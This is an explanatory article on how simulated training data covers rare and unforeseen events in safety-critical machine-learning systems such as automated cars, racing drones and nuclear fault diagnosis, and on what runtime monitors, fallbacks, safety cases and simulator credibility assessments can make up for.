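# Simulated training data and unexpected events: judging coverage, and what monitoring and supervision can make up for

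## Simulated data, unexpected events and the safety case

Simulated data consists of training examples that a computer program generates, rather than examples recorded in operation. The program may be a physics code, which computes temperatures, pressures or flight paths from equations, or a rendering engine, which draws camera images of an artificial street. It can also be a learned world model, which is a neural network that predicts how a scene will continue, or an interactive virtual environment, in which a system tries out actions and receives their consequences. Developers use these examples for machine learning, in which a program (the model) fits its parameters to examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

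Training on simulated data matters most for cars, aircraft and nuclear plants, because the events these systems most need to handle are too rare or too harmful to record. No operator will drain the coolant from a working reactor to record what the instruments show. A test team cannot have a child run in front of a moving car even once, and a training set might need thousands of examples in different light. Rules that keep airliners apart make collision courses so rare that recordings would never fill a training set.

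In a learned component, a gap in the training examples is also a gap in the design. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that data determines the behaviour of a learned program, much as instructions determine that of a classical one. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, goes further and describes the training data as the specification. An engineer may write only that the system must find people in an image, and the images and labels then determine what the model treats as a person. Anything the simulator leaves out is therefore missing from the specification too, and nobody will find the omission by reading the written requirements.

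What the data should contain depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of declared conditions, such as weather, place, speed and traffic, in which the developers intend it to operate. Coverage is how much of a stated set of conditions, or of their combinations, the data contains. A modest data set can include all 50 values of an ODD with ten attributes of five values each, but not all of the roughly 9.8 million combinations. Even a data set with every combination would contain only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a single high-definition video frame holds over six million numbers, and nobody can supply a complete set of inputs for a camera in the open world.

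### Three kinds of unexpected event

An unexpected event is a situation in operation that the developers did not foresee, or foresaw but did not represent adequately in the data. The term covers a rare combination of conditions inside the ODD, a condition outside the ODD, and something nobody listed. These need different remedies, as the following example shows. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an automated vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles with a pedestrian nearby, and must not collide with vulnerable road users. Suppose the pedestrian is a child, and the ODD consists of town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain but not in snow.

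Training data may contain many examples of children, vans, dusk, rain and glare, but none of a child running out between two vans at dusk, in rain, while an oncoming car's headlights glare on the wet road. The model may not fill this gap reliably from neighbouring examples. According to Adelard, the output of such models is often a badly behaved function of the input, with many edge cases, so good results on either side of a point are weak evidence about the point itself. The remedy for a rare combination is more data. The developers know the elements of the scene, and if the simulator can draw all of them faithfully, generating a few thousand variants takes computing time but endangers no one.

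If it snows, more pictures of children would not help much, because the road is slippery and flakes cover the camera. The developers could add snow to the ODD, but the ODD would still have limits. The system has to detect when it has crossed the limit. It can do this because the developers have named the limit and can measure it with a thermometer, an estimate of visibility or a weather report. A component called a runtime monitor checks the system in operation and raises an alarm when there is reason not to trust the model. The fallback is what the system does after the alarm, such as slowing, stopping, switching to a simpler controller or asking a person. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives an exit from the ODD and ice over a sensor as examples of when a car needs a fallback.

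A fallback is meant to bring a machine to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop at the roadside. For road vehicles this state is fairly clear. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which contains draft guidance for the UN's vehicle rules, describes a full stop with the parking brake on and possibly the hazard lights. Other machines cannot reach a stable state so easily. An airliner cannot stop in the air, and a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down.

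Suppose the child is playing inside a large cardboard box and shuffles off the kerb in it, a scene that no one thought to simulate. It is a dry afternoon and the car is well within its ODD. A model with the categories "person", "vehicle" and "litter" may well classify the box as litter, which a car may drive over. To protect the child, the car needs a fallback that works without identifying what is in the road. The car could, for instance, keep to a speed from which it can stop within the distance that its sensors show to be clear, and brake for any solid object that enters that distance. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds stops in about 10 metres from 36 km/h and in about 18 metres from 50 km/h. If a child could appear 10 metres ahead, the car must therefore slow down beside the vans before anything enters the road.

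That rule makes trips slower and causes a fair number of stops for empty boxes. It also leaves some unlisted events uncovered, such as a wall that falls on the car from the side. A fallback of this kind guards against a class of consequences (here, hitting something ahead), and somebody still has to choose the class.

"Outside the ODD" and "out-of-distribution" mean different things. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the model's training data by some stated measure, whereas the ODD is a declaration about conditions in the world. The box in the road lies inside the ODD but is probably OOD. Black ice on a sunny morning lies outside an ODD that excludes ice, yet the camera image may look ordinary. Developers can build monitors for either condition, or for signs of uncertainty in the model itself, but all of these monitors make two kinds of error. A monitor's miss rate is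 the share of dangerous cases in which it raises no alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it raises one.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that can lead a car to cause an accident even when every part is working. The car may misperceive its surroundings, cope badly with variations in sensor input, or make a decision that the people around it do not expect. ISO considers these hazards particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. A separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics and software.

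In the standard's model, an accident combines a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's specification or performance, with a triggering condition, which is a specific condition in the scenario that activates the weakness. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The poor classification is the insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. Nothing has broken, so the usual protection against broken parts does little good. A second camera of the same type merely duplicates the weakness, as the software company itemis points out.

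Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a software vendor's introduction, explains that ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether each scenario is safe and whether anyone knows about it. On the street with the parked vans, the areas might contain the following.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A child walks along the pavement in daylight, and tests show that the car passes at a proper distance. | A child runs out at dusk in the rain, and tests show that the car brakes too late. |
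| Unknown | A child rides a new sort of scooter that no developer has seen, and the car happens to give way. | A child crosses in a cardboard box, and no test or trip has yet revealed that the car drives on (area 3). |

Developers work to shrink the unsafe column. For a known unsafe scenario, they can improve the system, restrict what it may do, or hand authority to someone else. Area 3 is harder because they have to find the scenarios first. The standard therefore requires enough coverage of the intended operating environment to discover unknown triggering conditions, according to *Driving safety forward* from BSI, the UK's standards body.

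Simulation can find some area 3 scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that encodes a layout, such as an occluded view or a narrow passage, as a structured text file and runs it in the Unity 3D engine against the navigation software of an autonomous system. If a safety measure g drops below zero at any moment during the run, the tool treats the layout as a triggering condition and flags an area 3 scenario. (If g were the clearance to the nearest obstacle minus half a metre, a pass at 40 centimetres would qualify.) The file then serves as a reproducible record of the failure. Because the layouts use symbolic coordinates and a limited vocabulary, this kind of search is good at finding rare combinations, but it will not produce the child in the box unless somebody has first added such boxes to the vocabulary.

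Whatever the search misses remains as residual risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the standard as requiring developers to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria, and to keep monitoring in the field. An acceptance criterion might be a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which developers can take from traffic statistics. To argue that they meet it, they might complete an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Developers don't need to list the unknown scenarios to gather this evidence, but they do need to test in conditions that include them, and a simulator provides those conditions only to the extent that it contains the same scenarios.

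The four areas do not correspond directly to the three kinds of unexpected event. Snow is a known unsafe condition for the car in the example because the developers explicitly excluded it. The combination of dusk, rain and glare belongs to area 3 until a test exposes it. An event that nobody listed is unknown by definition but may well be harmless, like the new scooter. A monitor that responds to unfamiliarity will raise false alarms for these harmless events.

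### The safety case and its two routes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a claim, for example that within its ODD the car hits pedestrians who emerge from between parked vehicles no more often than the acceptance criterion allows. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones, such as that the car detects the pedestrian early enough and that the brakes respond in time, until evidence can support each one directly. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records from operation. If a test result comes from a simulator, the argument also needs to claim that the simulator resembles the street closely enough, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the simulator. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety case holds only while its stated context and assumptions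 hold. An unexpected event often means that one of those assumptions has failed.

Regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control, and are now starting to require them for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted global rules for these vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as based on a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk, show that their virtual testing tools are credible, and monitor performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to a society's moral concepts. Deciding whether a risk is too large is therefore partly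 a social judgement, even when test results show how large it is.

Developers can support an acceptable safety claim about unexpected events in two ways. They can show that the model handles the event, using data coverage and test results as evidence. Or they can show that the system detects when the model may not handle the event and stays safe anyway, using evidence about the monitor, the fallback, and the time between the alarm and the potential harm.

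Most systems will need both, and simple arithmetic shows how they combine. Let *e* be the number of events per hour, *f* the probability that the model fails in one, *m* the monitor's miss rate among those failures, and *b* the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. If every failure without a successful fallback ends in an accident, the accident rate is

*e* × *f* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*].

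In an invented example, one event occurs every 100,000 hours, with *f* = 0.2, *m* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.05. The model alone would have 2 accidents per million hours, and adding the monitor and fallback would reduce that to 0.29. A perfect fallback would reduce it only to 0.20, because the monitor would still miss some failures. Halving *f* with more training data would reduce the 0.29 to about 0.15 if the miss rate stayed the same. The miss rate might rise, though, because the failures that remain after retraining could be the ones that most resemble normal operation.

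Developers can measure neither *e* nor *f* in advance for an event that nobody listed. They cannot test the model on it or argue from coverage, so the safety case can rely only on detection and fallback. A miss rate from tests on listed events is weak evidence about unlisted ones, and the case depends heavily on safeguards that work without recognising anything.

A human supervisor, who can advise, correct, stop or take over from the system on the spot or remotely, can replace the monitor, the fallback or both. Under the driving automation levels that ISO uses, the driver performs the fallback at levels 1 and 2, a user on standby performs it at level 3, and the system performs it at levels 4 and 5. Supervision is attractive because most people would immediately understand an unexpected event such as a giggling cardboard box. But Adelard warns that supervision is effective only if the person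 can identify when to intervene and can then reach a safe state. A supervisor therefore also has an *m* and a *b*, and the safety case needs evidence for both.

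## Finding out what a simulator leaves out

Developers generate simulated data mainly with physics codes, rendered scenes, learned world models and interactive environments. A reviewer can find many of a simulator's omissions by asking what goes into it, what comes out, and who or what decides which events occur.

### Four ways to generate events

A physics code for a reactor needs a description of the plant, a starting state such as full power, and an initiating event. An analyst writes that event into the input file, for example as a coolant pipe leak of a certain size. The code divides the plant into small volumes and uses conservation of mass, energy and momentum to compute each volume's state a fraction of a second later. It repeats this step until the transient (the disturbance and the plant's response) is over. A separate calculation covers the neutrons in the core. *Artificial Intelligence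 in Reactor Physics* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists build high-fidelity data sets for this purpose, using deterministic methods, which solve equations for the neutron population as a whole, and methods that involve chance, such as Monte Carlo codes, which follow individual neutrons along random paths.

The output is a set of curves for temperature, pressure, flow and power. Each run already has a correct label because the analyst chose the leak. Two thousand runs with different leak sizes give two thousand labelled accidents, all of them leaks. A valve that sticks half open will appear only if somebody writes it into the input file.

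A rendering engine starts from three-dimensional models of streets, vehicles and people, and a script that sets what moves where. It then computes the light that reaches each pixel of a virtual camera. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that an engine from the software company rFpro reproduces reflections, shadows, motion blur and rolling shutter (a distortion in cameras that read an image row by row), but cannot run in real time at this level of detail. The engine also labels individual road markings and signs. Whoever writes the script decides which events occur, and can use only the objects in the engine's library of models.

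A learned world model has no script or library of this kind. Its developers train it on recordings, and users give it a starting image, a text prompt or a series of driving actions. The user chooses the general event, while the training recordings and chance determine the details. The result doesn't automatically come with precise labels, so if a user asks for a crowded street market, a person or another program may still have to mark everyone in it.

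Interactive environments are for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the consequences of its own actions. Suppose a landing controller practises in a simulated aircraft. At each step it receives the height, speed and wind, moves the controls, and gets back the next state and a reward, a number that is high for a soft touchdown and very low for a crash. The designers choose the starting conditions, the gusts and the reward, but the controller's own behaviour also affects which events are in the data. Once it has learned to fly a steady approach, it will rarely get into a steep one, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

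Such an environment may use a physics code, a rendering engine or a world model internally, but it has to respond to actions, which a replay of recorded traffic does not do. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the van behind continues on its recorded path and drives through it. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving calls this kind of test open loop. In a closed-loop test, the simulated objects react to the car's actions.

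### Four gaps to check

Simulated sensor data may look different from real data. For instance, the camera images may be too clean, or the wet asphalt may have too little texture. Developers can check for this by building the same scene on a test track and in the simulator, then comparing how often the model detects a dummy in each.

A simulator may also get dynamics wrong, meaning how things move and respond, and small errors can reverse a test result. Suppose a child emerges from behind a van, 1.5 metres from the path of a car doing 36 km/h, which needs about 10 metres to stop. A simulated child who walks at 5 km/h reaches the car's path after about 1.1 seconds. The car covers nearly 11 metres in that time, so it has just enough room to stop. A child who runs at 11 km/h takes half a second, which leaves the car only 5 metres. (The crossing pedestrian target in the EUR-Lex text's track tests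 moves at 5 km/h.) Engineers can measure friction on a test track, but they have to estimate from recordings how children behave in traffic.

Simulators often model the physics well in one area and crudely in another. Zhang and colleagues cite a reactor physics book's recommendation that specialists couple their codes consistently, so that a high-performing model in one field does not depend on an overly simple one in another. For a reviewer, the most accurate part of a simulator is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole.

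The content gap consists of events that are missing altogether, such as the child in the cardboard box. A short formula shows why better realism does not close this gap. Let *s* be a kind of event and *x* everything the sensors record. The probability that the simulator produces a given recording is

*P*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *P*(*x* | *s*),

where the sum runs over all kinds of event. Better rendering and physics improve *P*(*x* | *s*), which is how each event looks and unfolds once the simulator has produced it. But if nobody included the child in the box, *P*(*s*) is zero for that event, and it stays zero however good the graphics become.

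Developers can improve a simulator's appearance and dynamics by comparing it with recordings and correcting the differences. When content is missing, the simulator contains nothing to compare, so developers need sources that they did not create, such as accident reports, field recordings or the recollections of experienced operators. Convincing graphics may make omissions harder to notice, because a reviewer watching a lifelike street has little reason to wonder what never appears in it.

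Finally, the labels or consequences may be wrong even when the simulated scene is accurate. A rendering engine can label a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van, and training on many such labels may teach the model to report people it cannot see. The cardboard box is a harder case because whether it is passable depends on what is inside. The EU's track tests require a car to avoid impassable objects, such as a dustbin, and not to brake harder than 5 m/s² for passable ones, such as a small branch. If the environment's designers give no penalty for driving over boxes, reinforcement learning will favour driving over them. Fixing these errors requires someone to review the labelling rules and rewards.

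### Domain randomisation

Developers commonly use domain randomisation to deal with gaps in appearance and dynamics when they don't know the exact real values. They train the model on many varied versions of a street instead of tuning the simulator to match it perfectly. For the street with the parked vans, the procedure could be as follows.

1. The developers list the parameters they can vary, such as time of day, rain, headlight brightness, tyre friction, camera noise, and the child's clothing and speed.
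2. They choose a range for each parameter, usually somewhat wider than they expect in reality.
3. For every new scene, the program draws a random value from each range, runs the simulation and saves the sensor data with its labels.
4. The developers train the model on all the scenes together. Since the colour of the child's coat changes at random, the model gains nothing by relying on it, and has to use features that remain informative, such as shape and movement.
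5. They test the model on real recordings and adjust the ranges if it fails.

If the ranges are wide enough, a real street may look to the model like one more variation.

The method is also good at producing rare combinations. Suppose dusk makes up a tenth of the range for time of day, heavy rain a fifth of the range for weather, and strong glare a twentieth of the range for headlights. If the program draws the values independently, about one scene in 1,000 combines all three, so 100,000 scenes would contain about 100 examples. But generating more scenes would never produce a child in a cardboard box, because no parameter has a value that produces one.

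Developers could add a parameter that places solid objects of random shape and texture in the road. This is sensible and would probably help with the box. But, as with a fallback that brakes for any solid object, a person has still chosen the class of event. Randomisation only varies the objects within that class, so it would not produce a sinkhole.

Wider ranges also have drawbacks. Drawing each parameter independently can produce unrealistic scenes, such as heavy rain on a dry road, unless the developers specify which parameters must vary together. A model trained on many scenes with extremely low friction may learn to drive too cautiously on ordinary roads.

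### Can a world model produce events nobody scripted?

World models may get around the content gap, because their training videos contain things no simulation engineer has listed. Waymo, the Alphabet company that operates driverless taxis, made this argument when it announced its World Model on 6 February 2026. A spokeswoman told TTNews that older simulators are limited by the on-road data companies collect, and that the new model can explore situations Waymo's fleet never observed.

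Waymo (2026) built the model on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to generate both camera images and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a palm-lined tropical street under snow, an elephant, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car.

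Engineers can use text prompts to change the weather in these scenes or to create an entire scene. They can edit the layout by moving road users or changing traffic lights. They can also supply different driving actions to find out, for instance, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulated camera and lidar data.

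The examples do support part of Waymo's argument. In a conventional rendering engine, somebody has to build the elephant and animate its walk. With a world model, a prompt may be enough, and the network fills in details that the engineer never specified. For example, a prompt that mentioned only the flood could, in principle, have produced the floating furniture in Waymo's scene of a flooded cul-de-sac.

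Somebody still has to think of the flood, though. Engineers could try to get around this by generating thousands of scenes from vague prompts, such as "something strange in the road". They would probably find events that nobody on the team had listed, but the training videos would strongly influence which events appeared. People film tornadoes and elephants because they are spectacular, and may have filmed far fewer children shuffling off a kerb in a box. How often an event appears in the generated scenes is therefore poor evidence of how often it happens on the road. Someone also has to notice the useful scenes and decide what the car should have done in each.

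It is also hard to check whether the unusual scenes are accurate. If no Waymo car has met an elephant, the company has no lidar recording of its own to compare with the generated one. Waymo says dashcam conversions are the most realistic because they start from actual footage, but an ordinary camera records no lidar data, so the model has to infer it. The model also has to fill in missing data when engineers change the route of a recorded drive. According to Waymo, methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene break down visually if the new route is too different, while its own model remains realistic and consistent. But if no camera saw behind a parked van, the model's view of that space is a guess, even if it is consistent with the rest of the scene.

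Waymo appears to use the model for both training and testing. The company says it is preparing its driving system for rare scenarios and creating "a more rigorous safety benchmark". Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the driving system will train on edge cases in the generated worlds. Using one world model for both purposes is risky because the tests can contain the same errors as the training data and so fail to reveal what the car learned wrongly. If simulated floodwater always behaves like a shallow puddle, a car can learn to drive through floods and still pass the simulated test.

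Waymo's announcement includes no validation method, error rates or comparison between generated and measured lidar data, so "hyper-realistic" remains the company's own description. The published scenes are good evidence that engineers can generate unusual events on request, but much weaker evidence that a car trained on those events would handle the real ones.

### Assessing a simulator for a stated use

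A simulator's credibility is the degree to which its results can be trusted for a stated use. The same simulator may be good enough for testing brakes on a wet road but useless for testing whether a camera detects children at dusk. The EU regulation on EUR-Lex sets out an assessment of what the simulator can do, how accurate and correct it is, what training its users need, and whether it suits the operational design domain. The assessment determines the limits within which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence.

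Suppose a manufacturer wants to show in simulation that its car stops for a child who runs out between parked vans in the rain. The manufacturer has to describe this objective, the simulator's assumptions and known limitations, and how far simulated results may differ from real ones. The depth of the assessment depends on how severely an error could harm people and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. The potential harm and the influence are both high here, so the manufacturer would presumably need to do the full assessment.

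It would then carry out verification, which checks whether the program correctly implements its own equations. Engineers compare its results with exact solutions where these exist, estimate numerical errors, and search widely for combinations of inputs that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour. They also vary the inputs slightly to see which affect the result most. In this example, those would probably include tyre friction and the child's speed.

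Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The manufacturer chooses measures, such as the detection rate or the moment when braking starts, and decides how closely the simulated and real values must agree. It also estimates the uncertainty in the input data, parameters and model structure, and calculates the combined effect of these uncertainties on the result. The regulation requires safety margins that reflect this uncertainty. In an invented example, the simulated car stops up to 0.9 metres further from the dummy than the real car does in paired tests. If the manufacturer wants a clearance of 0.5 metres, it should count a simulated run as a pass only if the clearance is at least 1.4 metres.

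The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook" and keeps every version of the simulator that produced data for certification. The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests.

The EU procedure remains current in late 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) added requirements for automated valet parking in March but did not change the credibility assessment. In June, governments adopted UN rules consisting of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of cars, buses, lorries and other vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). That documentation is an obvious place to start for a reviewer who wants to know what a simulator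 leaves out.

According to a United Nations notice (2026), Regulation No. 185 takes effect on the date specified in its text for every party to the underlying treaty that has not objected or opted out. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the accompanying guidance as a draft, with a revised version due in September. Participants in talks about extending virtual testing to other UN vehicle rules have yet to agree on credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

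The credibility assessment is most useful for appearance and dynamics. It covers content mainly through a check that the simulated data sufficiently reflects the relevant ODD, so a simulator with no cardboard boxes could pass. Under the EU text, manufacturers should also choose validation scenarios so that the simulator will perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios. No finite set of comparisons can prove that it will, and the claim is weakest for events that differ most from those compared. The procedure applies to simulators that manufacturers use for validation, so developers who use simulated data only for training would have to adopt the checks voluntarily.

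In the EU, a manufacturer cannot obtain approval through simulation alone. The approval authority must also conduct or witness physical tests on a track and on the road.

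## Testing simulation-trained systems on real and unfamiliar events

Developers need to test a simulation-trained model separately on real versions of the simulated events it was trained on and on events its simulator never contained. A good result on one test is only weak evidence that the model will do well on the other.

Drone racing provides clear evidence of how systems trained on simulated events handle the real versions, because teams can crash a one-kilogram drone, repair it and fly the same track again. Nuclear fault diagnosis is more informative about events missing from the simulator, because researchers can leave a whole type of accident out of the training data and then see how the model classifies it.

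### From simulated to real flight

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions on an indoor track using only its onboard sensors and computer. One part of Swift estimates the drone's position, orientation and speed from a camera and motion sensors, and corrects the estimate whenever it detects a racing gate. The other part, the controller, is a small neural network that turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

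The controller learned to fly by reinforcement learning in a simulator that computed lift, drag, motor speed and battery voltage for 100 drones at once. It received a reward for progress towards the next gate and a penalty for crashing. Training ran for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

The team then flew three runs on the real track, about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system measured exactly where the drone was. Comparing these measurements with the drone's own estimates gave them a statistical model of its perception errors. In the same way, they worked out how real accelerations differed from simulated ones. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the controller for another 20 million steps. They also fitted the simulator's aerodynamic model to recordings from that track, so the finished simulator suited one particular place. (The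 human pilots had a week to practise there.)

To find out how much the real data mattered, the team compared Swift with three alternatives: a controller trained only in an idealised simulator, one trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. All four finished the track under idealised conditions. With realistic perception errors or aerodynamics, none of the alternatives completed a lap, while Swift succeeded in every setting. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had used the real data. Given the same model of perception errors, the alternatives got further round the track, but only Swift finished reliably. Because the comparison took place in simulation, it is better evidence that the recordings were useful than that the alternatives would have crashed in the hall.

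On the real track, Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by hitting a gate, four by hitting its opponent and two because it was slower. The controller had practised flying through gates many times, but it had no information about opponents. Its input consists of 31 numbers that describe the drone's own state, the next gate and the previous command, so better aerodynamics would not have prevented the collisions with opponents. Human pilots could recover from a crash if their drones still worked, but Swift had not practised this. A change in lighting could also make its perception fail.

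### What a simulator predicted about its successor

Later systems need less equipment. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone from Delft University of Technology that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The drone had one camera and a motion sensor, and the organisers allowed no motion capture at any stage. It completed two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reached about 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, although neither finalist recorded a finishing time in the last heat.

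Its controller went from the simulator to the real drone without further training. For most versions of the controller, the team had varied the drone's physical parameters by 40% or more during training. Domain randomisation worked here but failed in the Swift comparison, so a reviewer cannot accept or reject it in general. The two teams used different simulators, ranges and controllers, and the results don't show which difference mattered.

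Bahnam and colleagues also checked how well their simulator predicted real flights. They ran each of six controllers 100 times in simulation with parameters varied by 30%, and all six succeeded in about 90% of the runs. Real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but simulated crash rates were a much less reliable guide to safety, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the position estimate from the camera.

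The most reliable controller succeeded in 88% of 43 real flights, close to the simulated figure. Another succeeded in only five of seven, but seven flights are too few to prove a discrepancy with simulation. A controller with a true success rate of 90% would do this badly or worse about 15% of the time. The causes of the two crashes are more informative than their number. Both happened when hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and its readings then threw off the position estimate. The team then made the drone use accelerations predicted by a physical model whenever the measured ones differed too much from them, and the next three flights succeeded.

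Loose camera cables also picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes, but the drone completed the full track with half its images corrupted. It managed this by rejecting gate corners that appeared too far from where its estimated motion implied they should be. This check, like the rule of braking for any solid object, does not depend on recognising the particular problem.

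In a race with four autonomous drones, MonoRace flew into a slower one that it was about to lap. Like Swift, it could not detect other drones, so the developers could foresee such a collision but had not represented it.

*SkyDreamer* (2025) takes the transfer from simulation further. A single learned system turns rough outlines of the gates, extracted from camera images, directly into motor commands, and it has flown manoeuvres such as an inverted loop in reality. Using outlines probably makes the transfer easier because they contain no texture or lighting for the simulator to get wrong, but they also leave out any other drones.

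### Separating the contribution of real data

Most developers mix simulated and real examples, so a good score for the finished model doesn't show what either kind contributed. MonoRace's gate detector, for instance, learned from 3,500 synthetic images and 500 real ones. The team made the synthetic images by randomly distorting pictures of gates, pasting them onto photographs of places such as warehouses and car parks, and varying the colours and noise. This saved a great deal of manual labelling. But we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the detector would have worked without the real images, or nearly as well without the synthetic ones.

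To find out, developers need to train the same network several times and test every version on the same real images, taken in places not used in training. The following results are an invented example.

| Training images | Gates detected in real test images |
|---|---|
| 3,500 synthetic | 72% |
| 500 real | 81% |
| 3,500 synthetic and 500 real | 90% |
| 4,000 real | 92% |

Training on synthetic images alone scores 20 percentage points below the version with 4,000 real images. Adding 500 real images closes 18 of those points, or 90% of the gap. The second row is essential for judging the simulator because it shows that the synthetic images added only nine points to what 500 real images could achieve alone. Without it, a reader might credit the synthetic images with most of the final score.

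For a safety case, developers should repeat this comparison for each important condition, because an average over all images would hide differences between conditions. For example, synthetic images might raise the score by 15 points at dusk, leave it unchanged at noon, and lower it in rain if the simulated rain looks wrong.

Such a comparison cannot reveal failures on events that are missing from the test images, such as the appearance of a second drone.

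### What a closed-set classifier does with a new fault

Nuclear researchers have studied the problem of events missing from training data for more than 30 years. A diagnosis model takes signals such as temperature, pressure and flow, and identifies the accident that best explains them. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical one, trained with a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor. It classifies the plant's state as normal operation or one of three types of accident.

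This is a closed-set classifier, which means that it has to assign every input to a type on its list. The network first computes a score *z* for each type, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the types on the list. The probabilities always add up to 1, so there is nothing left over for "none of these".

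Suppose a model is trained to identify three accidents: a leak of reactor coolant, a ruptured tube in a steam generator, and a break in a main steam pipe. For a coolant leak like those in the training data, it produces scores of 9, 4 and 3, which the softmax function converts to a 99% probability of a coolant leak. For a kind of fault absent from the training data, it produces scores of 2, −3 and −4. These much lower scores might have served as a warning, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The differences are the same as before, so the model again gives a coolant leak a probability of 99%.

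Real networks make this kind of error too. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023) notes that most deep learning methods for fault diagnosis assume a closed set, meaning that every fault belongs to a type seen in training, and often assign unknown faults to known types with too much confidence. In a control room, a confident wrong diagnosis can do more harm than no diagnosis, because the operators may begin the procedure for the wrong accident.

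### The "don't know" answer

Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1994) identified the problem early in *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ*, alternatively titled "some networks don't know that they don't know". They argued that a classifier should answer "don't know" when an event lies outside its accumulated knowledge, which requires a measure of how close a new input is to the training examples. Multilayer perceptrons, then the most popular networks for the task, had no such measure.

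In the following year, Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995), in *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated a probabilistic neural network on simulator data for Unit 1 of the San Onofre plant in California. In its basic form, a network of this kind compares the new input with every stored example of an accident type and averages the similarities:

*s*ₖ(*x*) = average of exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²) over the examples of type *k*,

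where *d* is the distance from the input *x* to an example and *σ* sets how quickly similarity declines. With *σ* = 1, an example at distance 1 contributes 0.61, and one at distance 5 contributes about 0.000004. If every type has a very low average, the network can answer "don't know". The designers still have to choose *σ* and the threshold. If *σ* is too large, the network accepts almost anything, and if it is too small, the network rejects a slightly larger version of a familiar leak.

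The approach did not solve the problem. In *Hybrid identification of nuclear power plant transients with artificial neural networks*, Embrechts and Benedek (2004) still described "don't know" events as especially challenging and proposed a hybrid network to deal with them. Researchers now call the task open-set recognition.

In *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) tested one widely used method, OpenMax, at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. OpenMax records the typical pattern of scores for each known type. If a new input's pattern is unusually far from all the recorded patterns, OpenMax moves most of the score to an extra "unknown" type before applying softmax. Developers can add it to an existing classifier without retraining.

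The researchers simulated the three accidents from the example above, left one out of the training data at a time, and built three networks for each case. The three networks differed only in their activation function, a simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. When the missing accident was a coolant leak or a tube rupture, OpenMax caught every example. When it was a steam-pipe break, OpenMax caught 99% of examples with one activation function, 89% with another and 38% with the third. This difference could not be predicted from accuracy on known accidents, because all nine networks diagnosed the accidents they had trained on with 100% accuracy.

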